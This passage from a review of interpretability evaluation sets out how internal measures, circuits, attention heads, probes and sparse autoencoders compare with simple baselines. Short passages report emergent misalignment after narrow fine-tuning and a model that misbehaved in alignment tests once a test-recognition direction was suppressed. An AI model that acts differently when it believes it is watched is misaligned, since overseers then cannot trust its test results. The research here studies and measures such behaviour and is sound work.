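Some overlap would also occur by chance. The SFT model's circuit contained 46.0% of all heads, so a random selection of the same size would keep about 46% of the original circuit, and one the size of the RL model's circuit would keep about 51%. The SFT circuit therefore overlapped with the original only slightly more than a random one would, and the difference in circuit size accounts for about five points of the 16-point gap in overlap between the two models. Rojas Nunez and colleagues offer a plausible account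 of why RL preserves abilities, but they haven't shown that circuit overlap predicts forgetting across many runs.

### Predicting emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also cause new bad behaviour, as in emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested how well the training loss predicts it. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using different learning-rate schedules. Other language models then scored its answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100. The table gives the correlations between the loss and the average scores:

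| Questions | Number | Alignment score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to invite harmful answers | 320 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary user questions | 200 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Original test questions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The correlations are positive because runs with a lower loss also had lower scores, meaning that models that learned the bad advice better behaved worse elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues used only 24 or 50 of the harmful or ordinary questions, the correlations fell to between 0.26 and 0.45, so a small test can make the relationship look much weaker.

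They had hoped to find a schedule that taught the financial advice equally well with less broad misalignment. On the 320 harmful questions, a run with a lower loss never scored more than about two points above one with a higher loss. But all these runs used one model and one dataset, so they don't show that the loss can be used to compare different kinds of training data.

The loss also can't identify which questions a model will answer badly. For this, Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded *before* the narrow fine-tuning:

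1. Give each question to the original model and record its activations in the last layer, without generating an answer.
2. Measure the strength of the activations along 150 random directions.
3. Fit a lasso regression, a linear model that drops inputs of little use, to predict how harmless the answer to each question will be after fine-tuning.

The R-squared on held-out questions was between 0.22 and 0.52, depending on the data and the method of summarizing the activations. The typical error was 16–21 points, compared with 24–27 points when predicting the average score every time.

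Zhang and colleagues tested this only against predicting the average and against shuffled scores. They also found that scores from the pretrained model, before it had learned to follow instructions, had an average correlation of 0.30 with the final scores on the same kinds of question. This gives a slightly harder baseline, with an R-squared of about 0.09, so the activations contain more information than the earlier behaviour did. A more demanding baseline would be a simple classifier that uses only the question's wording, because activations partly encode the topic, and some topics may just be riskier.

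They also found that when a question's activations were similar to those of the training prompts, those activations tended to change in a similar way during fine-tuning. Similarity between activations at the end of the prompt explained 84% of the variation in one middle layer but only 26% in the last. This result predicts changes in activations, which isn't the same as predicting how the model will behave.

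### When rival rules don't differ in weight size

The weight norm can help predict which of two outcomes a network will reach only if the outcomes differ in weight size. They do in modular addition, where memorizing a large enough training set takes a larger norm than the rotation circuit does. But when two rules both fit the training data with weights of similar size, the norm can't be used to tell which one the network has learned. The same problem limits the use of average norms for detecting backdoors.

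In an early example, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers to turn statements into questions. In every training sentence, such as "The dog will chase the cat that can climb", the first auxiliary verb was also the main one, so a model could learn to move either the first or the main auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can bark will sleep", where only moving the main auxiliary, "will", produces a proper question. A second task, changing the tense of verbs, was ambiguous in a similar way.

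Researchers trained models on two tasks, using ten random seeds at each of five depths from 2 to 10 layers. On both tasks, models of intermediate depth were the most likely to learn the rule based on sentence structure, often long after they had mastered the training data. Weight norm per layer grew during training at every depth they examined, as did attention sparsity, which is how strongly attention heads concentrate on a few words. The shallowest models had the largest norms and the sparsest attention but never learned the structural rule. Training loss didn't identify the best depth either, because it ended up similar at all depths.

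On both tasks, the depth that generalized best did have the highest tree-structuredness score, which measures how far a model processes a sentence as phrases nested inside larger phrases. To calculate it, Murty and colleagues compare the model's representation of each phrase within the sentence to its representation of the same phrase alone. They search for the tree of phrases that makes these differences smallest, then calculate how much smaller they are than for random trees. The models that failed to generalize also had trees resembling real grammar, so the successful models differed in how closely their computation followed a tree.

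The evidence is limited because Murty and colleagues compared the measures at only three depths per task. Picking a depth at random would be right on both tasks one time in nine. The comparison also doesn't show whether tree-structuredness can distinguish two models of the same depth trained from different seeds.

### Attention patterns on familiar inputs

The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues is a stronger test because it has 270 models and includes a baseline. Their main predictor is whether a model has a *hierarchical head*. A string breaks the nesting rule if, at any position, the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. A hierarchical head consistently gives such positions either more attention than the others or less. They looked for these heads using only familiar strings.

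Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The head was present in 68% of all the models that did so. Li and colleagues also tried a random forest based on general attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight, and a baseline that used only the training settings. The table gives AUC scores on held-out models, where 0.5 is chance:

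| Predictor | Random held-out models | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The simple baseline predicts better when the new models use the same settings as earlier ones. It performs at chance when Li and colleagues hold out all the models with a particular depth and weight decay. This is almost unavoidable, because the 30 models in each held-out group differ only in width and random seed, and width had no significant effect on which rule they learned. The second column therefore mainly shows that attention patterns distinguish models *within* a setting, where the baseline has almost no information to tell them apart.

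Li and colleagues didn't include the weight norm in this comparison, but their weight decay results suggest it would be a poor predictor. Weight decay made two-layer models more likely to follow the nesting rule, but made one- and three-layer models more likely to count brackets. If it also reduced the norm at every depth, a smaller norm would predict different rules at different depths.

A repeat of the test used 79 models that turned statements into questions. These models had the same settings and differed essentially only in random seed, so the settings couldn't predict differences between them. The presence of an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary verb in familiar sentences predicted which rule a model applied to unfamiliar ones, with an AUC of 0.76.

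Li and colleagues tested whether these heads produce the behaviour by replacing their attention with equal attention to every earlier position. The two main types of hierarchical head in the bracket models are violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to positions that break the nesting rule, and sign-matching heads, which do so only if the string ends at such a position. On unfamiliar strings, the replacement made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less, but made those with sign-matching heads follow it more. In the question models, it changed the average result by less than one percentage point.

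The evidence that a head can predict a rule while working against it is a little weaker than it sounds, because the surprising result applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When they classified heads by familiar strings, as the prediction requires, removing the attention patterns tended to reduce nesting behaviour for both types.

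Testing the intervention only on familiar strings would also have been misleading. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on those strings by just 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24. A model may be able to answer correctly on familiar inputs using other methods that fail on new ones.

Causal evidence can still help researchers choose what to measure. In a 2025 study cited by Li and colleagues, Jing Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors in simulated unfamiliar situations better than features without one.

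## How to test whether an internal measure adds to a baseline

In the bracket experiment, whether attention heads or training settings predicted better depended on which models Li and colleagues held out. Design choices like this have decided many comparisons between internal measures and baselines, so a fair test has to settle them in advance. These are the steps in order, each with the mistake it prevents:

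1. Choose baselines that use the same data as the measure. A measure that uses held-out labels can beat the weight norm just because the norm doesn't use them.
2. Include every training setting that varied between the networks, since the measure may only reflect those settings.
3. Test how much the measure improves a prediction that already uses the baselines. Even a high correlation can be redundant.
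4. Intervene to break the usual link between the baseline and the outcome. Statistics alone can't separate quantities that always change together.
5. Change the weights without changing the network's outputs. This catches measures that respond to how the weights are arranged and not to what the network computes.
6. For forecasts, report correlation, lead time and false-alarm rate together, because each is easy to inflate on its own.
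7. Fix every threshold before the test runs. A threshold chosen afterwards partly fits the accidents of those runs.

### Choosing the baselines

The right baselines depend on what the measure needs:

| The measure uses | Compare it with |
|---|---|
| The final weights | Norms, layer statistics, the largest and smallest weights |
| Training examples | Training loss, training accuracy, margin |
| The path of training | Learning rate, batch size, steps taken so far, the loss curve |
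| Labeled held-out examples | Held-out loss and accuracy |

A measure can be useful even if it predicts less well than a baseline that uses more data. Training accuracy ranked the larger networks studied by Unterthiner and colleagues better than layer statistics did, but someone who has only the weights can't calculate training accuracy.

The training loss belongs among the baselines even when the experimenter tries to keep it constant. When Jiang and colleagues tried this, small differences in loss remained, and the loss had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.149 with the generalization gap, about twice that of the weight norm.

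They also tested whether each measure carries information beyond the training settings. For pairs of networks, they calculated how much knowing which network has the higher measure helps identify which has the larger generalization gap, when up to two settings are already known. They repeated this for every choice of settings and kept the lowest score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Parameter count scored 0 because depth and width determine it. The weight norm scored 0.004, the path norm 0.024 and scaled sharpness 0.054. Even the true gaps, with random errors of about five percentage points added, scored only 0.050.

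This test can't hold all seven settings fixed at once, because no differences between networks would be left to explain. Training several seeds for each combination of settings solves the problem, because networks with the same settings then differ only in their seed.

### Added prediction, with numbers

Suppose an internal measure has a correlation of 0.70 with the generalization gap. The weight norm has a correlation of 0.90 with the gap and 0.75 with the measure. The partial correlation between measure and gap, controlling for the norm, is:

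(0.70 − 0.90 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.75²)) = 0.025 / 0.288 ≈ 0.09

The norm alone has an R-squared of 0.90², or 0.810. Adding the measure explains a further share of what is left, equal to the square of the partial correlation:

0.810 + 0.190 × 0.09² ≈ 0.811

The measure therefore adds almost nothing, despite a correlation that would look impressive on its own. The table compares it with two other hypothetical measures:

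| Measure | Correlation with gap | Correlation with norm | Partial correlation | R-squared with norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.811 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.907 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.90 | 0.964 |

Measure B is a much weaker predictor than A on its own but adds far more, because it overlaps little with the norm. Measure C predicts nothing on its own but adds the most. This can happen when a measure tracks a part of the norm unrelated to the gap, such as arbitrary differences in scale. Including the measure in the prediction corrects the norm for those differences.

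*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in research on what language models represent. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. They then subtract the score of a baseline probe that uses only the word. But suppose the activations contain only the information that the word doesn't provide, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the activations would score below the baseline, even though they contain information the baseline lacks.

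Hewitt and colleagues instead give the second probe both the word and the activations, then subtract the score of a probe given only the word. In ELMo, an early language model, the simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer above the word embeddings and 0.16 in the second. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information the word already provides.

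The baseline also needs a flexible enough form. On CIFAR-100, for example, Jithendrakumar's jump count seemed to add predictive value beyond depth only when the analysis assumed that every extra layer has the same effect.

### A test on 60 circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested the added value of representational measures on real circuits for induction, the copying ability described earlier. An automated search extracted 60 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, running three times per model on tokens from each of four frequency levels.

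The outcome was how much of the model's accuracy each circuit kept. Structural measures describe the circuit's connections, such as their number, while representational measures describe the activations. Bayat Makou and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation, in which a model fitted to 59 circuits predicts the remaining one:

| Predictors | Cross-validated R-squared |
|---|---|
| Structural measures | 0.706 |
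| Representational measures | 0.535 |
| Both | 0.663 |

Adding the representational measures lowered R-squared by 0.043. Extra predictors can lower R-squared on held-out data because the fit also picks up noise, though they can never lower it on the data used for fitting. The extra measures didn't help with this many circuits, but they may still contain some information. The best single predictor among them was the final probability of the correct token, with an R-squared of 0.364. This is an output, and using it requires no theory of the representations.

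The analysis omits an obvious baseline, the model each circuit came from, which alone accounts for 75% of the variance in the outcome. Predicting each circuit's outcome from the average of the other 11 circuits in the same model would therefore give a cross-validated R-squared of about 0.70, practically the same as the structural measures.

Pooling the models also produced misleading correlations. Across all models, a circuit's size had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of its connections that appeared at every frequency level, but within single models the average correlation was 0.01. Separate regressions for each model would avoid this problem, but with only 12 circuits per model, they overfit badly and predicted worse than a constant guess.

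Representational measures did raise R-squared, by 0.130, when Bayat Makou and colleagues predicted a different outcome, how well circuits found at one token frequency work at another. That analysis also pooled the five models, so differences between models may explain part of the gain.

### Imperfect baselines

A measure can seem to add something new when the baseline is only a rough indicator of what matters. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, so ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths. This false result appeared in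 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

More data makes the problem worse, because even a small leftover correlation becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false-positive rate of 25%, instead of the intended 5%, for 30,000 observations with correlations of only 0.2 and a measurement quality that psychologists usually accept.

The weight norm can be computed exactly, but it may be a noisy indicator of an underlying property, such as how strongly training constrained the network. Suppose that property has a correlation of 0.9 with the generalization gap, and that the norm and an internal measure each have a correlation of 0.9 with the property. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated and that neither contains any other information about the gap. The norm, the measure and the gap then all have correlations of 0.81 with one another. Controlling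 for the norm, the partial correlation between the measure and the gap is 0.45, and adding the measure to the norm raises R-squared from 0.66 to 0.72.

The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the internal measure captures a different property from the norm. Both may be imperfect measures of the same property, just as two thermometers give a better estimate of the temperature than one. One check is to add a second simple indicator, such as the path norm, and see whether the internal measure still helps. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly.

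### Interventions and functionally preserving changes

When a baseline and the outcome change together in ordinary training, an intervention can separate them. For example, when Howe's interventions let networks grok at unusual weight norms, an alarm based on the norm no longer gave advance warning, but an alarm based on representations still gave some.

Changing the internal measure directly is harder. It can be added to the training loss as a penalty, but Jiang and colleagues point out two problems. The penalty may make training more difficult in other ways, so a bad result isn't evidence against the measure. The optimizer may also tend toward low values of the measure without the penalty, in which case adding it changes little.

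A separate test is to change the weights without changing the network's function, which shows whether the measure depends on the function or on how the weights implement it. Rescaling changes the raw norm, and resetting unneeded layers changes alpha. A measure that fails this test can't be a general law, but it may still predict generalization among ordinarily trained networks. It is therefore useful to report how much the measure changes compared with its usual spread across trained networks.

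The baseline should go through the same test. If a measure is unaffected by rescaling and the norm isn't, the measure may add predictive power beyond the norm only because it corrects for scale, as happened with measure C. The normalized margin or the path norm would then be a fairer baseline.

Circuit measures need an even simpler check, which is to repeat the search on the same network. In the largest of the five Pythia models, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches at the same token frequency, but the circuits performed almost equally well on one another's test data. A measure that depends on exactly which connections a circuit contains can therefore vary between searches of the same network.

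### When to record the measure

Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that recording a measure at the moment of grokking can give the wrong picture of the final network. Truong, who also worked on the norm-clamping experiments, studied the effective rank of the embedding:

effective rank = e^(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is direction k's share of the sum of squared singular values. The effective rank is 8 if eight directions have equal shares and close to 1 if one direction dominates.

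Truong trained two-layer networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the norm at several levels and using six seeds at each. In the networks that fully generalized, the effective rank at grokking was typically 3 to 5 times its settled value. On addition, the rank took about another 18,000 steps to settle, roughly as long as the networks had taken to grok. In a one-layer transformer, the rank at grokking was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its settled value.

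The early reading can also miss differences between networks that appear later in training. At two neighbouring norm levels on addition, the effective rank was 46 and 48 at grokking, but 42 and 12 by the end of training. The networks at the first level never quite reached 100% test accuracy, and their embeddings hardly simplified.

A measure may not settle even with longer training. In some runs with weak weight decay, the rank stayed near 22 for a while after grokking, then fell to about 4 as the weight norm roughly doubled. Truong therefore checks that the final value has levelled off and marks runs that ended too early to tell. Because the norm also changes after grokking, a comparison with a baseline should record both quantities at the same step.

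### Comparing warnings

For forecasts, the fairest way to compare a measure with a baseline is to set their thresholds so that both have the same false-alarm rate, then compare lead times.

The runs without the event also have to be realistic, as Howe's trap language showed. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, a study of sudden changes in fields such as ecology and medicine, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify classes of systems that always show the usual warning signs but never change suddenly.

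The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the event is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training runs will suddenly gain some ability, and an alarm goes off in 90% of these runs and 10% of the others. That makes 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third are correct.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Truong also gives a good example of setting thresholds before an experiment. When LayerNorm was added to a small transformer, 25% of the fall in effective rank came before grokking, compared with 87% without it. A natural explanation was that LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs.

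To test this, Truong added a simpler normalization that removes only the scale of the embedding. Before the run, Truong wrote down two conditions the explanation had to meet. Less than 40% of the fall in rank had to come before grokking, and the rank correlation between weight norm and effective rank after grokking had to be below −0.30. The correlation was −0.56, which met the second condition, but 90% of the fall came before grokking, so Truong rejected the explanation. Someone who chose the conditions after the run could easily have reported the correlation as support.

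### Small samples and pooled checkpoints

An early version of Truong's experiment had only four or five norm levels per task. On the addition task, the rank correlation between the norm level and the time the effective rank took to settle was 0.95. With nine levels, the correlation fell to 0.29, and Truong withdrew the original interpretation.

Detecting whether a measure adds to a baseline takes more data than detecting a strong raw correlation. With 30 networks and one baseline, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.37 in absolute value to be statistically significant. Measure A's partial correlation of 0.09 would need about 500 networks to reach significance. A nonsignificant result from 30 networks therefore doesn't rule out a moderate contribution.

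A negative result is more convincing if the same method can detect a real effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that circuits for rare and common tokens perform the same computation, even though the connections differ. To check their method, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The method detected the difference in all six models they tested.

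For pooled checkpoints, as in the study of spectral entropy, a standard approximation for the effective number of independent observations is:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

Here N is the total number of checkpoints, m is the number per run, and c is the correlation between checkpoints from the same run. With a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 checkpoints from ten runs of 100 provide about as much information as 11 independent observations.

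Cross-validation should therefore hold out whole runs. If it holds out single checkpoints, the predictor can learn to recognize a run from its neighbouring checkpoints. The 60 circuits have a similar problem, because each prediction could draw on 11 other circuits from the same model. Holding out a whole model at a time would be stricter but would leave only five independent tests.

### How much freedom a baseline should have

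A weak baseline makes any new method look good. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, measure this problem in scientific uses of deep learning. They define simple baseline strength as:

(baseline score − trivial score) / (deep-learning score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a predictor that always gives the same answer or follows a fixed rule. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means it matches the deep-learning model. In one task, predicting how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor has a correlation of 0.862 with the true values and the deep-learning model has 0.973. A baseline that reached 0.950 would have a strength of 0.088 / 0.111, or about 0.79. If the trivial score were 0 instead, its strength would be 0.98, so a baseline's strength depends heavily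 on the choice of trivial predictor.

Ellington and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 5 write baselines for 36 tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. The median baseline strength was 95.5%, and in 12 tasks the typical baseline matched or beat the published model.

The same formula can compare a baseline with an internal measure, but it doesn't show whether the measure adds anything to the baseline. The norm alone has an R-squared of 0.81, and measure B alone has 0.16. A constant guess scores 0, so the norm's strength is 0.81/0.16, or about 5. But adding measure B to the norm raises R-squared from 0.81 to 0.907.

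One objection is that a baseline with enough freedom is no longer simple. Claude's instructions were to write a "reasonable" baseline, not a simple one, and 47 of the 157 successful scripts used a neural-network library. In at least 23 tasks, Claude could also read the published score to beat, though not the test answers. In a separate comparison on nine tasks, average strength was 0.88 for one attempt of up to 30 minutes and 0.96 for five hours of repeated attempts. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Claude could read the published scores only in the longer runs.

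Trying many simple baselines and reporting the best can also make a chance result look real. If someone tests 20 independent baselines, none of them related to the outcome, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. The remedy is to choose the baseline on one set of runs and test it on another, with the same amount of tuning for the baseline and the internal measure.

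Tuning the baseline too much matters less when the internal measure still outperforms it, as Howe's attention head did against a loss threshold chosen in hindsight. If the loss threshold had done better, the comparison would have been much harder to interpret, because its advantage might have come from the hindsight.

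## What a tie with a baseline says about an explanation

Suppose researchers find a circuit and claim that it explains why a network generalizes. They turn it into a measure, and the measure predicts generalization no better than the weight norm does. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. A correct explanation of a behaviour should help to predict that behaviour.
2. A measure that predicts no better than a trivial number has added nothing to the prediction.
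3. Therefore, the measure's success at prediction is no evidence for the explanation.

The argument is broadly right, but it needs some qualifications, and its conclusion is much weaker than the claim that the explanation is wrong.

### What the argument establishes

An explanation only has to predict the behaviour it covers. For example, the circuit for modular addition explains how a network adds, not when it will grok. A tie with the weight norm at predicting the grokking step therefore doesn't test that explanation.

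A tie also has to mean that the measure adds nothing when combined with the baseline, which equal scores alone don't show.

A measure's success is evidence for the explanation behind it only if the measure would be less likely to succeed were the explanation wrong. Suppose the explanation has a 50% chance of being correct, and a measure based on a correct explanation has a 90% chance of predicting generalization well. If the weight norm is a poor predictor, a measure based on a wrong explanation might have only a 10% chance of predicting well, so success raises the probability that the explanation is correct to 90%. But if the norm is a good predictor, a measure based on a wrong explanation could predict well by tracking the norm. If its chance of predicting well is also 90%, success leaves the probability at 50%.

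A tie with a baseline lowers the probability that an explanation is correct only if correct explanations are more likely than wrong ones to beat the baseline. For example, if correct explanations beat weight norm half the time, wrong ones beat it a tenth of the time, and both otherwise tie with it, a tie lowers the probability from 50% to about 36%.

A correct explanation can easily tie with or lose to the weight norm, because the mechanism it describes may itself change the norm. On the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, for example, the norm falls because an efficient circuit lets weight decay shrink the weights. The norm may then predict generalization better than a direct measure of the circuit does, because the norm is less noisy. Suppose the circuit causes the test accuracy, and its true strength has a correlation of 0.9 with that accuracy, 0.95 with the norm (ignoring the sign)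 and 0.8 with the circuit measure. If the errors are unrelated, the norm's correlation with accuracy is about 0.86 and the circuit measure's is 0.72.

Beating the baseline doesn't prove the explanation either. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many sparse features. They point out that a useful predictor need not be a variable the model uses. The attention heads in Li and colleagues' question models are an example, since removing their attention patterns hardly changed the models' behaviour.

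### Prediction, intervention and usefulness

Researchers disagree about what counts as good evidence for an explanation. Instrumentalists treat explanations as tools for prediction, so they want an explanation to predict behaviour not yet observed. For them, a tie with a baseline is a serious problem, because anyone who only wants the prediction should use the baseline, which is easier to compute. This view has a difficulty, because explanations can make the same predictions on all the data so far and different ones on new inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this underspecification and considers it mainly a problem for methods based on prediction.

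Others prefer to change a component and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. This helps exclude measures that only correlate with the outcome, but the result can be ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input is either 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off B changes nothing, so a researcher could conclude that A is the whole circuit, but switching off A instead would suggest that B is.

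More specific interventions distinguish the rival explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation based on B alone. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation based on A alone. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will do this.

An intervention can also create the effect it seems to reveal. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 example from Makelov and colleagues, who edited a model's activations along a direction with two parts. One part carried information about a concept but had no effect on the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the model's answer by passing information from the first part to the second, a route the model doesn't normally use.

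On the pragmatic view, an interpretability method has to beat simple methods at something useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team defends this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends first trying methods such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail.

In one example, Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in a set of alignment tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to recognizing tests from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The result was useful even though nobody had a complete explanation of the model.

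A critic commented on the post that this kind of reasoning steers people away from curiosity-driven research, whose benefits are hard to foresee. There is some evidence for such benefits. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

### Sanity checks with random networks

A random control is useful on any of these views. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) examined maps that highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a classifier's decision. It found that these maps could still look plausible after the classifier's weights were randomized. A plausible map is therefore not evidence that the method has found what the classifier learned.

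*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for testing many regions at once. The paper proposes a similar check for interpretability methods:

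1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Apply it to B copies of the network with random weights.
3. Count the copies that score at least as high, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, with 100 random copies, and 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20.

In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. When the task was to classify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

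The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the representations of the individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The tie only removes the evidence that training taught those layers to compute that information.

A third experiment used probes to predict the coordinates of places from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The word embeddings alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was clearly significant. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the layers with geographical information that was already in the embeddings.

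### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder stores each feature's direction. SAEs are a good test case because researchers have judged them by prediction, intervention and usefulness.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random controls:

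- **Fixed directions:** the feature directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- **Fixed activation patterns:** the encoder stays random, and only the directions learn.
- **Nearly fixed directions:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The researchers used three main tests. For interpretability, a language model described each feature, and a second model used the description to predict which passages would activate it. For probing, a single feature had to identify a property such as a text's topic or sentiment. For editing, for example, they transferred feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

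The controls nearly matched the trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these scores don't all come from the same control. The table shows one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model:

| Version | Share of activation variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
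| Nearly fixed directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The control that matched the trained SAE at editing is also only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training selects, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

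Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have almost no chance of matching a given true feature exactly, but training can move them much closer to it. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, though this limit still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction.

The scores look closer than they are because the scales don't start at zero. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, and an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on editing, because the editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone. Measured from 0.5, the control with fixed directions achieved 87% of the trained SAE's gain on probing but only about a quarter of its gain on editing.

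On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so a control that matches them there means little. Across the combinations of model and control, each with three seeds, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

These results are mainly evidence about the metrics. A high score doesn't show that an SAE has found the features a model uses, partly because some of its tens of thousands of features will match any given topic by chance. The results don't show that the trained features are wrong, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing current evaluation methods, not SAEs in general.

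The direct evidence about features comes from artificial data with known true features. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth design did better. The data also lacked the correlations between features that real networks have.

Some metrics also seem better than others. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, compared metrics with the known quality of 35 SAEs trained on artificial data. Probing scores tracked quality fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 on one group of tasks. Another metric, which measures how well an SAE helps remove a misleading association from a classifier, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35. Chanin couldn't test the interpretability or editing scores this way because they need real language.

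Chanin also measured how much a single SAE's scores vary across reruns of the evaluation. Two single scores must differ by about 0.035 on probing, or 0.016 on interpretability, for the difference to be reliable. By this standard, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing is a tie, while 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability is a small but real difference.

Another control randomizes the language model and trains the SAE normally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on random models had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. As with the BERT probes, the features may reflect patterns in the text that random layers preserve, so they could be interpretable without revealing anything about what the model learned.

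### High scores without the explanation

Part of the problem may be how researchers score explanations. In one common test, a language model reads an explanation of a feature and some short passages with words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reconstructed the marks in 1,001 stored runs of this test, covering 500 features of GPT-2. Passages that didn't activate the feature had 3.6 marks on average, and those that did had 1.9.

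A rule that only counts marks had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Chen gave this rule the number of marks on the inactive passages, but a rule without that information still beat the language models on 500 new features, by 90.2% to 84.4%. The result for a second model, Gemma, was inconclusive because it had only 27 runs.

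Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks too. When Chen matched the marks on the two kinds of passage, the counting rule fell to chance, while the accuracy of the one original scorer still available hardly changed. A shortcut can therefore outperform a scorer that doesn't use it. However, a scorer trained on such data might learn the shortcut. A small model trained on similar stored passages without explanations scored 83% as high as the same model trained with explanations.

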